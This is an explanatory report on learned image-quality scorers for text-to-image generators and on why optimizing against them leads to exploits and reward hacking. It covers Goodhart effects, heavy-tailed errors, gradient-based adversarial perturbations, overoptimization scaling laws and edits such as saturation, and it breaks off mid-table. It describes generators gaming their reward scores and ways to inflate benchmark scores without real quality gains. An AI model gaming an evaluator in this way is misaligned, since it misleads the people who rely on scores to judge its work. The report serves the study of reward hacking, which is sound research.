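# How learned image quality scorers are exploited, and what this shows about AI evaluators

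## How learned image scorers are built and used

A learned image scorer is a model that takes an image, or an image and its text prompt, and returns a number meant to track quality. Depending on the scorer, quality may mean beauty, technical soundness, fit to the prompt or the likelihood that people will prefer the image. Developers of text-to-image models, called generators below, rely on scorers because human ratings are slow and expensive, while a scorer running on a single consumer graphics card can rate thousands of images a minute. However, some changes to an image raise its score without making the image better.

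In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, for an attractive face. They then gave a blurred copy of the result to GPT-Image-2, a far stronger generator from 2026, and asked for an unattractive face with the same structure. Four widely used scorers rated the Stable Diffusion image higher despite its visible artifacts: 0.79 to 0.51 on ImageReward, 20.52 to 20.03 on PickScore, 0.30 to 0.26 on HPSv2.1 and 9.23 to 7.55 on MPS. The pair is an illustration from a larger study of faces and proves little on its own.

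### CLIP and CLIPScore

Many scorers start from CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and another for texts. The encoders turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N real pairs and adjusts the encoders to raise the cosine between the image and text vectors of each real pair and lower it for the N² − N mismatched pairings. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The batch size was 32,768, which gave about a billion mismatched pairings per step.

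This trains the model to match images with captions. The model learns about image quality only to the extent that captions on the internet mention it, and few captions mention flaws such as a sixth finger.

CLIPScore turns the cosine into a measure of prompt fit. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it for a text vector c and an image vector v as

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

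The factor 2.5 only rescales the scores. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine and rarely observed one above about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores over the range from 0 to 1. For example, a cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75.

Hessel and colleagues made CLIPScore for judging captions, where the image stays fixed and the text varies. One of their tests paired each image with a true caption and a copy with one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. People who evaluate image generators use the same formula with the prompt fixed and the image varying, and success at spotting a wrong noun is weak evidence of success at spotting a bad picture. The encoder that Hessel and colleagues used also works on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a square picture 1,024 pixels wide to that size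 removes about 95% of its pixels and can remove small defects too.

### Aesthetic predictors

An aesthetic predictor drops the text and rates beauty from the image alone. The best-known one is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the open-data nonprofit LAION, built in 2022. An image first passes through CLIP's image encoder, whose weights stay frozen. A small network then maps the resulting vector to a single number. According to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), the second version of the predictor has five such layers on top of CLIP, and training adjusts only these, using a regression loss such as the mean squared error:

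loss = average of (predicted score − average human rating)²

The simplest variant has a single linear layer. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's report on its generator DALL·E 2, describes one that computes the score as w · v + b, where v is the image's CLIP vector, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The scorer therefore ranks all images by how far their CLIP vectors extend in the direction of w. Any edit that moves an image's vector in that direction raises its score, regardless of what the edit does to the picture.

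The LAION predictor was trained on ratings from three different sources. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) pieced together where the ratings came from using code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted video. About 60% of the 428,632 training images are photographs from AVA, a dataset drawn from an English-language online photo contest, with an average of 210 ratings per image. Another 34% are AI-generated pictures from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, which has an average of 1.2 ratings per image, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of that dataset's ratings. The remaining 6% come from LAION-Logos and were rated by 18 volunteers.

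The raters also answered different questions. LAION describes the predictor's output as an estimate of how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10, but contest voters judged photographs against a theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower marks. A model trained on the raw averages can therefore learn to give gloomy subjects lower scores. Averaging also hides disagreement, which in AVA was greatest over unconventional photographs. Schuhmann kept the simple architecture because, as Taylor and colleagues quote him, it worked best "just from visual inspection".

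### From choices to scores

Preference models learn from choices between two images made for the same prompt, which avoids the problem that different people use a 1-to-10 scale differently. Developers then need a rule connecting choices to scores, and almost all use the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

The model gives every item a positive strength and assumes that people choose item A over item B with probability

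P(A over B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B))

Writing each strength as e^s, where s is the score, and dividing top and bottom by e^s(A) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function of the score difference. Training looks for scores under which the recorded choices were as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing, over all recorded pairs,

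loss = −log P(chosen image over rejected image)

Suppose a scorer gives image A 1.0 and image B 0.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 69%. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, and training pushes the two scores apart. If the annotator picked B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes them together. The size of the push equals the predicted probability of the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. If 70 of 100 people prefer A, the pushes balance at a difference of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so the difference between the two scores represents the share of people who prefer A.

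Pairwise training easily accommodates ties and rankings. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind PickScore, sets the target for a tie to one half for each image, which pulls their scores together. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues) splits annotators' rankings of four to nine images per prompt into pairs, so nine images yield up to 36 comparisons. The DALL·E 2 report describes the simplest version, a linear model on CLIP vectors fitted to 15,000 comparisons to predict which of two images a person would prefer.

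This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it, and a PickScore of 20 cannot be compared with an ImageReward of 0.8. Both images in a pair share a prompt, so training does little to determine how a picture of a castle should score relative to a picture of a cat. In the opening example, PickScore's gap of 0.49 means it predicts that about 62% of people would choose the attractive face, but a system that always takes the higher score will pick that face every time.

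### Five preference models

Three other scorers are often used alongside PickScore and ImageReward. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) introduced HPSv2 in *Human Preference Score v2*, and HPSv2.1 is a later release. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the video company Kuaishou, introduced MPS in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, for which they collected separate judgments on different aspects of an image. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) introduced HPSv3 in *HPSv3*.

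| Scorer | Base model | Human comparisons | Who chose | What they were asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H | 583,747 | 4,375 users of a web app | Click the image you prefer, or declare a tie |
| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-text model similar in purpose to CLIP | 136,892 | Hired annotators | Rate prompt fit, fidelity and overall quality, flag harmful content, then rank |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H | 798,090 | 57 contractors | Rank by appeal and prompt fit, with looks first in a conflict |
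| MPS | CLIP ViT-H with added cross-attention | 918,315 | 198 crowd workers, including 28 inspectors | Rate aesthetics, detail, prompt fit and overall quality from 1 to 5 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus users of the generator Midjourney | Choose by aesthetics, prompt fit and coherence |

The last column explains much of the difference between the scorers. Wu and colleagues told their contractors in writing that a clearly better-looking image should win even if its rival fits the prompt better. In one of their examples, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the winning picture has elf ears where the horns should be, and the losing one is blurred and badly deformed. HPSv2 therefore learned from labels that put clearly better looks ahead of prompt fit. Under ImageReward's annotation guide, printed in the appendix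 of *ImageReward* (2023), a less toxic image ranked above one that followed the prompt more closely. Kirstain and colleagues gave no criteria, and later noticed that PickScore often picks prettier images than plain CLIP does, sometimes ones that fit the prompt less well.

Zhang and colleagues had annotators judge "detail quality" separately, looking for distorted faces, hands and limbs. PickScore agreed with these judgments 56.7% of the time and ImageReward 58.3%, where chance is 50%. A scorer that barely tracks defects in faces and hands is poorly suited to penalizing artifacts on a pretty face, as in the opening case. MPS reached 85.2%, though the comparison somewhat favors it because it had trained on the same kind of labels, while the other models had to reuse their one overall score. To judge detail, MPS takes a list of words as an extra input ("face", "hands", "limbs", "texture" and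 so on) and attends only to the related parts of the prompt. Even MPS put the flawed face ahead in Mannering and colleagues' example, so separate labels for detail don't guarantee that a scorer will penalize such flaws.

On Kirstain and colleagues' test set, PickScore matched the users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing, under a rule that gives half a point for some ties. The paper calls this superhuman performance. However, the annotators were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who did not know what the users had in mind, and with only 500 test examples the sampling error is about two points. Accuracy also depends on the test set, since each one records the preferences of a particular group looking at particular pictures under particular instructions. According to Ma and colleagues, HPSv2 scores 83.3% on its own test set,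 63.8% on PickScore's and 65.3% on HPSv3's.

HPSv3 does best on the last two sets, with 72.8% and 76.9%. Most of the gain seems to come from the larger base model. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP model under the same conditions, it reached only 63.5% on HPSv3's test set. HPSv3 also predicts a margin of uncertainty around each score, which added 0.6 points on the same test set.

### No-reference metrics and vision-language judges

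Older measures of technical quality compare a damaged image with its undistorted original. Generated pictures and most photographs on the internet have no such original, so no-reference quality metrics estimate from the image alone how blurred, noisy or compressed it looks. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of these metrics, ARNIQA, learns from images its developers degraded on purpose, and that its score reflects the distortions it detects. Such a metric can't measure how well an image fits its prompt. It may also give a high score to a sharp, clean picture with an anatomical error such as a duplicated arm, because that is not the kind of distortion it was trained on.

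Vision-language judges are general models that take images and text as input and answer questions about them. A judge can give an image a mark out of ten, but whole-number marks are coarse, so many images tie. VQAScore instead uses a probability from a model trained to answer questions about images. The model is given a question of the form "Does this figure show [the prompt]?" and, before producing a word, computes a probability for each possible next word. The probability of "Yes" is the score. Two images that would both get the answer "yes" might then score 0.71 and 0.93. The score also varies smoothly with the pixels, so an optimizer can follow its slope, which is much harder with a written verdict.

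HPSv3 falls between the two families. It is built on a vision-language model, but a small network replaces the written answer with a score learned from human choices.

### Five uses, and how hard each one pushes

The harm a flaw in a scorer causes depends on how intensively someone searches for high scores. This report calls that intensity "optimization pressure".

Filtering training data is the mildest use, because the images existed before the scorer and nobody had shaped them to score well. LAION ran its predictor over LAION-5B, which has 5.86 billion image-text pairs, and published subsets of the English-captioned images that scored above various thresholds. Taylor and colleagues count about 1.2 billion images at 4.5 or higher and about 625,000 at 6.5 or higher, roughly one in 9,400 of the whole collection. The cut can still be severe, and whatever the scorer undervalues is missing from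 every generator trained on the result. Stability AI pre-trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this data. Scorers also filter data for other scorers. Ma and colleagues kept only the top 10% of real photographs in each category by aesthetic score when they assembled the training data for HPSv3.

In benchmarking, a developer generates images for a fixed list of prompts and reports the average score. Learned scorers have partly replaced the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones and does not use the prompts. Kirstain and colleagues compared nine model configurations and found that ranking them by this distance almost reversed the human ranking (a correlation of −0.900 with the human ranking, against 0.917 for PickScore). Benchmarks put slow, indirect pressure on models, as developers keep the settings and models that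 score well and drop the others. Small differences in score may mean nothing. The two best models in Wu and colleagues' original benchmark scored 28.24 and 28.22 on animation prompts, while scores varied by about 0.14 between groups of 80 prompts.

Leaderboards such as LMArena use public votes instead of a learned scorer. Visitors enter a prompt, see images from two generators and vote for one. The site converts the votes into ratings such as Elo, a chess rating system that follows the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. After each vote, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. With the step size that Mannering and colleagues use in their simulations, a win between equally rated generators transfers 32 points. The votes closely resemble the data used to train preference models, and developers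 compete openly for them. Mannering and colleagues also report that most generators on LMArena's open-weight leaderboard have had some training on human preferences.

Picking the best of several outputs selects individual pictures for high scores. Xu and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt and kept the one with the highest ImageReward. If scores followed a bell curve, the winner would score about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Selection often improves results. In Kirstain and colleagues' tests, raters preferred PickScore's selection to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, and to an aesthetic predictor's selection 85.1% of the time. Selection considers only pictures that the generator would have made anyway, which limits the damage from errors in the scorer. Ma and colleagues loosen that limit by blending each winner with noise and generating again from the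 blend. Over four rounds, the average HPSv3 score rose from 11.59 to 12.84.

Scorers face the most optimization pressure when their scores are used as training rewards. A diffusion generator makes an image by removing noise in steps. Xu and colleagues' method, Reward Feedback Learning, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished picture, scores it with ImageReward and sends the gradient back through the scorer into the generator. The gradient specifies how each weight should change to raise the score. After thousands of these updates, the generator can produce pictures it would never have produced by chance, including pictures unlike any that the annotators compared. A related method, ReNO, leaves the generator unchanged and uses the gradient to adjust the random noise from which a single image starts. The gradient gives it equally precise information about what raises the score.

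### Noise, bias, exploits and reward hacking

Four kinds of failure are easy to confuse, and they call for different evidence.

People disagree about images, so annotators' choices contain noise, which is error with no consistent direction. Wu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on 78.1% of the pairs in their test set. Agreement ranged from about 62% for some pairs of comparable generators to 93% where one generator was plainly better. Collecting more votes per pair reduces the noise.

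In this report, bias means a scorer's steady preference for a feature outside what the scorer is meant to measure. Collecting more votes from the same population does not average the bias out, because it points the same way each time. The extra votes only make it more exact. Whether a preference counts as bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. PickScore's users click the image they like better, so if most of them prefer an attractive face, a higher score for it is a correct prediction. The same preference becomes a bias when a benchmark uses the score to measure how good the generator is. Agreement among scorers is only weak evidence against bias, because PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS were all built from CLIP models of the same size and can share a fault.

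An exploit is a change that raises the score without a matching gain in the quality it is meant to measure. Someone submitting faces to a benchmark could raise their score by adding the word "attractive" to each prompt. A developer who tries twenty prompt templates and keeps the one with the best score may find an exploit without knowing it. An exploit doesn't have to rely on a bias that people would notice in ordinary pictures. An adversarial perturbation, a small pixel change computed to move a model's output, can raise a score even though the picture looks the same to a person.

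Reward hacking occurs when a generator trained on a score learns exploits by itself, so that the score rises while quality falls. The score also rises when training succeeds, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Showing that quality has fallen requires a measurement from outside the training loop, such as fresh human judgments of the pictures or a count of their defects.

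## Theory of why optimizing a good scorer can make images worse

A scorer can agree with people most of the time and still mislead anyone who optimizes images to raise its score. Goodhart's law describes this pattern ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") but doesn't explain it, and several mechanisms can produce it. Under the mildest, images do improve, but less than the score suggests. Under others, quality is expected to stall or fall.

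### Picking the best of many

Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both quality and error follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. This scorer rates the better of two random images higher 75% of the time, which is in the range that preference models reach on their test sets.

Now suppose we generate 100 images and keep the one with the highest score. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen image's score is on average 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55 units above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of that lead, or about 1.77 units.

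Someone who could see true quality would have gained 2.51 units. The scorer delivers 71% of that improvement and reports twice what it delivers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell curves:

expected quality gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error's standard deviation doubles to 2, quality accounts for only a fifth of the top image's lead over the average score. The highest-scoring of 100 images then scores 5.61 units above average but is only 1.12 units better than the average image.

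Under this rule, a higher score always means higher expected quality, no matter how strongly pictures are selected by score. The rule explains why a developer's reported gains shrink when people look at the pictures, but not why the pictures get worse. Gao and colleagues point out that if quality falls, either the errors violate the rule's assumptions or some other mechanism is at work.

### Errors with heavy tails

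A very high score can come from high quality, a large error, or both, and the shape of the error distribution affects which is most likely. If quality and error both follow bell curves, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to combine a quality of 5 with an error of 5 as to combine average quality with an error of 10. Very high scores therefore still indicate good pictures.

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often than a light-tailed one, because the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). If a scorer's error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error on an ordinary picture. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for selection by threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently thinner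 tail, then the average quality of everything scoring above t falls back to the average for all images as t rises.

In a crude example, the bell curves are the same as before, but the scorer misreads one image in a thousand and adds between 100 and 1,000 points to its score. If a batch contains such an image, that image wins regardless of its quality.

| Images to choose from | Winner's score, bell-curve errors only | Winner's quality, bell-curve errors only | Winner's quality, one image in 1,000 misread |
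|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Testing the misreading scorer on batches of ten images would not reveal the problem. In a batch of 10,000, the image it ranks highest scores about 900 points above average but is no better than one drawn at random.

Selecting for high scores can yield pictures of below-average quality only if the scorer's errors are linked to quality, for instance because its largest errors fall on pictures with defects. Such a link can do harm even when the errors are not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, stronger selection raises quality without limit. They then gave a case in which dependence breaks this guarantee. The errors follow a bell curve and average zero at every level of quality, but only middling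 items have any error at all. Strong selection then settles on middling items, even though the scorer is unbiased.

Developers often try to limit the damage by penalizing the trained model for moving away from the original. They usually measure this movement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p_new(x)/p_old(x)) over the new model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty also fails when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, a model can raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This raises its average score by at least one point and its divergence by only about 0.013. With a threshold of one million, the same gain raises the divergence by only about 0.00003, because the model behaves normally almost all the time.

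Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scorers have such tails, using two reward models for language, the text counterparts of preference models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and 16,000 chatbot-written sequences with one of them. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. Searching for high-scoring token sequences did not easily produce enormous rewards either. Sampling gives little evidence about extremes that a stronger search might reach, and none of these tests involved images. CLIPScore cannot exceed 2.5, so its errors are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but a capped score can still contain rare errors that are large compared with the differences between ordinary pictures.

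### What a gradient can reach

Selection chooses among images without changing them, whereas an optimizer that follows the scorer's gradient can adjust every pixel. The simplest case is a linear scorer, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either +a or −a, and the optimizer moves each pixel value up or down by a small amount ε.

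If the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights, every term raises the score:

aligned change = 150,528 × aε

If coin flips decide the signs, most of the terms cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of

typical random change = √150,528 × aε ≈ 388 × aε

The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one of the same size. If faint random noise shifts the score by 0.01, equally faint noise with the right signs shifts it by 3.88. If people can't see the noise, the image's quality hasn't changed, so the whole gain in score is error.

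Selecting among random patterns would never find that pattern. The best of a million random patterns raises the score by about 4.9 times the typical change, and only one of the 2^150,528 possible sign patterns raises it by 388 times. For the same reason, a score that barely changes under random noise may still be easy to change with a deliberately chosen pattern.

Most deep networks are close to linear within a short enough distance of a given image. If perturbation size means the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, the factor of 388 between the gradient's direction and a typical random direction holds within that distance for any set of weights. If size means a cap on the change to each pixel, unequal weights lower the factor, to about 310 when they follow a bell curve.

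The 388 is a ratio, so it cannot be used to predict how far a particular network's score will move. A scorer with a very shallow slope might barely respond to either perturbation. The gradient also changes as the image does, so one large step may gain less than the linear argument predicts, although an optimizer can recompute the gradient after every small step. Finding the size of the effect requires measuring attacks on real scorers. Training a generator is further constrained because the gradient adjusts the generator's weights, and the generator can learn only patterns that those weights can produce.

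This makes it plausible that methods using the scorer's gradient find exploits more easily. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this hypothesis to earlier work, which proposed reinforcement learning as the more robust alternative. Reinforcement learning can work from the scores of finished pictures alone, without the gradient. But the paper found that generators trained this way also exploited a wide range of scorers and produced unrealistic pictures full of artifacts. An optimizer can therefore find exploits without the gradient, though having it may speed up the search.

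### Overoptimization curves from language models

Measuring when quality starts to fall takes a great many quality judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, then optimized a language model against a small one and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

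With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in the large model's score followed

- picking the best of n: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4. Picking the best of n outputs has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain would peak at n of about 150 and vanish at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

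Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further. For a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the small model's score but not the large one's, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs moving outside the small model's training range. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect a link between error and quality, since the reward models they examined looked light-tailed.

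These experiments date from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human choices without a separate reward model, so removing the explicit scorer does not prevent the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. Their theory treats possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, as in the selection argument. With M human comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true quality can be at most

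σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term reflects how hard the optimizer selects. The other term reflects what the data can teach: M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest, so no method can do better than choosing the best relevant response among those 2M. Optimizing beyond K ≈ log(pM) cannot raise this ceiling, though the formula does not say that quality must fall.

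Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters to make the choices. The peak gain grew in line with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model, against 0.803 for √M. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only 40%. If the formula carried over to images, the peak gain with HPSv3's 1.17 million comparisons would be less than a tenth higher than with ImageReward's 137,000. That figure is not yet reliable, because all these curves come from language models, and the experiments used another model's score to measure quality.

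### In what sense reward hacking is inevitable

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves what it calls the "inevitability of reward hacking" for image generators. A generator assigns probabilities to images, and its average score is the probability-weighted average of their scores. This average can't exceed the highest score, and equals it only if the generator always produces a top-scoring image. A generator trained only to maximize average score therefore has one optimum, which is to produce the same picture every time for a given prompt.

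The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, that the training objective does not reward staying close to the original model, and that no images tie for the highest score. If several do tie, the generator may output a mix of them. In practice, training may also fall short of the optimum because it runs for a limited number of steps.

Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean this loss of variety. Their proof concerns the training objective and applies even to a perfect scorer. In that case the one surviving picture would be the best possible, so the proof does not show that images get worse. It also explains why the collapse still happens when parts of the scorer are randomly switched off during training. The average over all the switched-off versions is another scorer with its own maximum.

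Adding a KL penalty of strength λ changes the optimum. The best distribution is then proportional to

p_original(image) × e^(score/λ)

Every image that the original generator could produce keeps some probability. If two images were equally likely at first and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 7.4 times as likely at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 times as likely at λ = 0.1. A weak enough penalty therefore gives nearly the same collapse as no penalty. The right strength is hard to predict. When Jena and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore, the larger one did well at λ = 10, while the smaller one broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1.

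### Drift off the manifold, or past the ceiling

Two papers from 2026 try to explain why the images get worse. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) give a geometric explanation. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all combinations. A trained generator turns noise into images on that surface. Preference training should make the better images on the surface more likely, but its updates can also push images off it.

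They prove that if a training step moves a picture's endpoint even partly at right angles to the surface, any small enough step takes the picture off the surface. This follows almost directly from geometry, and it does not establish that real updates move endpoints in this way or that pictures off the surface look bad. Han and colleagues accept that moving beyond the surface can help a weak generator. The definition of drift also needs some tolerance, because a generator that transforms bell-curve noise smoothly and reversibly gives every possible picture some tiny probability. In practice, drift has to mean moving toward pictures the original generator almost never produces.

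Han and colleagues showed this effect in a toy experiment, using a small generator trained on a curved surface in three dimensions with two preferred bumps and a rejected dip. They then applied FlowDPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected examples and has no separate scorer. At its most aggressive setting, 92% of the samples landed in the preferred regions, but none lay on the surface. When they added a term that anchors the generator to the preferred examples, 92.7% of the samples landed in the preferred regions and 92.2% lay on the surface.

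The evidence from real images is less direct. Han and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs chosen for legible text. At the usual guidance setting, FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered the HPSv3 score from 8.68 to 6.83. The anchored version raised both, to 0.87 and 9.46. These results fit the drift account, but they only compare scores, and distance from the surface was measured only in the toy example.

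*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to differences between prompts in how high an acceptable picture can score. The highest score for an acceptable picture of a gray wall may be well below the highest for a dragon at sunset. Training that uses one target for all prompts keeps trying to raise the wall's score after it has reached that maximum, and the score can then rise only if the picture becomes unacceptable. The paper's method instead estimates a separate target for each prompt from 50 sample images. Because several scorers are involved, the target is a Pareto frontier, the set of samples that no other sample beats on every scorer at once.

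The premise that prompts have different ceilings is sound, and 20 example prompts with clearly different score ranges support it. The proof is weaker. It states that quality falls once the score passes the ceiling, but does not derive this. The training loss it blames is

loss = C − weighted sum of scores

where C is the global target. Because C is a constant, it vanishes from the gradient, and training proceeds identically whether C is too high, too low or zero. The real difference is that this loss never stops pushing, whereas a squared distance to a target pushes less as the score approaches it.

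The experiments don't isolate the effect of the ceiling either. Ba and colleagues tested separate targets for each prompt without the rest of their method. The resulting generator scored higher than the original on both of the scorers they consider strong in 28.3% of cases, compared with 26.2% to 29.5% for global targets. It scored lower than the original on all four scorers in 6.7% of cases, compared with 2.6% to 3.7% for global targets. The full method reached 48.0% on the first measure, but it also discards scorers when it detects that they are causing damage. Human ratings offer some indirect support for separate targets, because raters preferred the full method to a global target 79.6% of the time but to separate targets alone only 68.8% of the time.

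The two accounts may describe the same event, since a picture may pass its ceiling by leaving the surface, but they predict different things. An experimenter could estimate each prompt's ceiling from pictures that people have accepted, then collect fresh human ratings throughout training. If the ceiling matters, quality should start to fall when a prompt's score passes it, and earlier for prompts with low ceilings. If drift matters, quality should fall as pictures move away from those of the original generator, even for prompts still far below their ceilings. Training with only an anchor, only a per-prompt stopping point, both or neither would test which prevents the damage.

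Picking the highest-scoring of n images is an easier way to test whether drift is the cause. It does not change the generator and makes no image more than n times as likely as before, so it largely rules out drift. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall when they did this with language models, which suggests that drift is not necessary there. If human ratings of images also fell as n grew, the cause would have to be the scorer's errors on images that the generator already makes.

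## Controlled edits of color, sharpness, text and visible defects

The most direct way to find a scorer's errors is to change only one property of an image and compare the scores before and after. Differences in subject or composition can't explain a change in score, because both versions show the same picture. But only people can judge whether a higher score is deserved, and few experimenters have asked anyone to rate the edited versions.

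### Saturation and brightness

*Guidance Matters* (2026) varied the saturation of 20 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. HPSv2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the photographs, and ImageReward scores also rose for 14. These counts show that the effect is common, but not how large it is. They also don't prove a bias, because people often like vivid color and nobody rated the edited photographs.

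Generators have a setting that raises saturation as a side effect. At each denoising step, the generator estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the results:

combined estimate = estimate without prompt + ω × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Raising the guidance scale ω makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but high values also produce garish colors and artifacts. For a Stable Diffusion XL picture of an astronaut riding a horse, the HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20. On the 200 prompts of the DrawBench benchmark, increasing the scale from 5.5 to 8.9 raised the average HPSv2 score from 28.44 to 29.05 and the average ImageReward score from 0.51 to 0.72. The LAION predictor's average score barely changed (5.57 to 5.60).

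Guidance changes prompt fit along with color, so part of those gains may be deserved. But a new method can win on benchmarks by effectively raising the guidance scale. To demonstrate this, *Guidance Matters* introduces TDG, a method that blanks out a random half of the prompt and steers the picture away from the weakened version. By HPSv2's scores, TDG beat ordinary guidance at a scale of 5.5 on 67% of 3,200 prompts, but won on only 47% against ordinary guidance at the equivalent scale of 8.3.

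Vision-language judges seem less sensitive to saturation. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five of them on image editing, where a judge compares a source picture, an instruction and the edited result. The judges rated 1,196 edits from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, quality and preserving the rest of the picture. Huang and colleagues then altered the edited pictures in ways meant to leave the requested edit intact, and the judges rated them again.

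Ratings vary even when the picture doesn't change, so the study counted a shift only if it exceeded both the variation between repeated ratings of one picture and the variation in an unaltered control. Changing saturation never produced a shift that large for any judge. Huang and colleagues point out that this test could still miss a small, consistent preference.

The best evidence on how preference models respond to brightness comes from *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026). Xu edited 210 photographs of real faces and scored them with the neutral prompt "a photo". Besides changing skin tone, Xu ran three comparison edits that left it alone. The first lightened or darkened everything except the skin by up to 15 units on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The second rotated all hues by up to 30 degrees. The third softened the whole picture, either with a Gaussian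 blur of up to 3 pixels or by shrinking and re-enlarging it.

| Edit | LAION predictor | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness outside the skin | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.002 |
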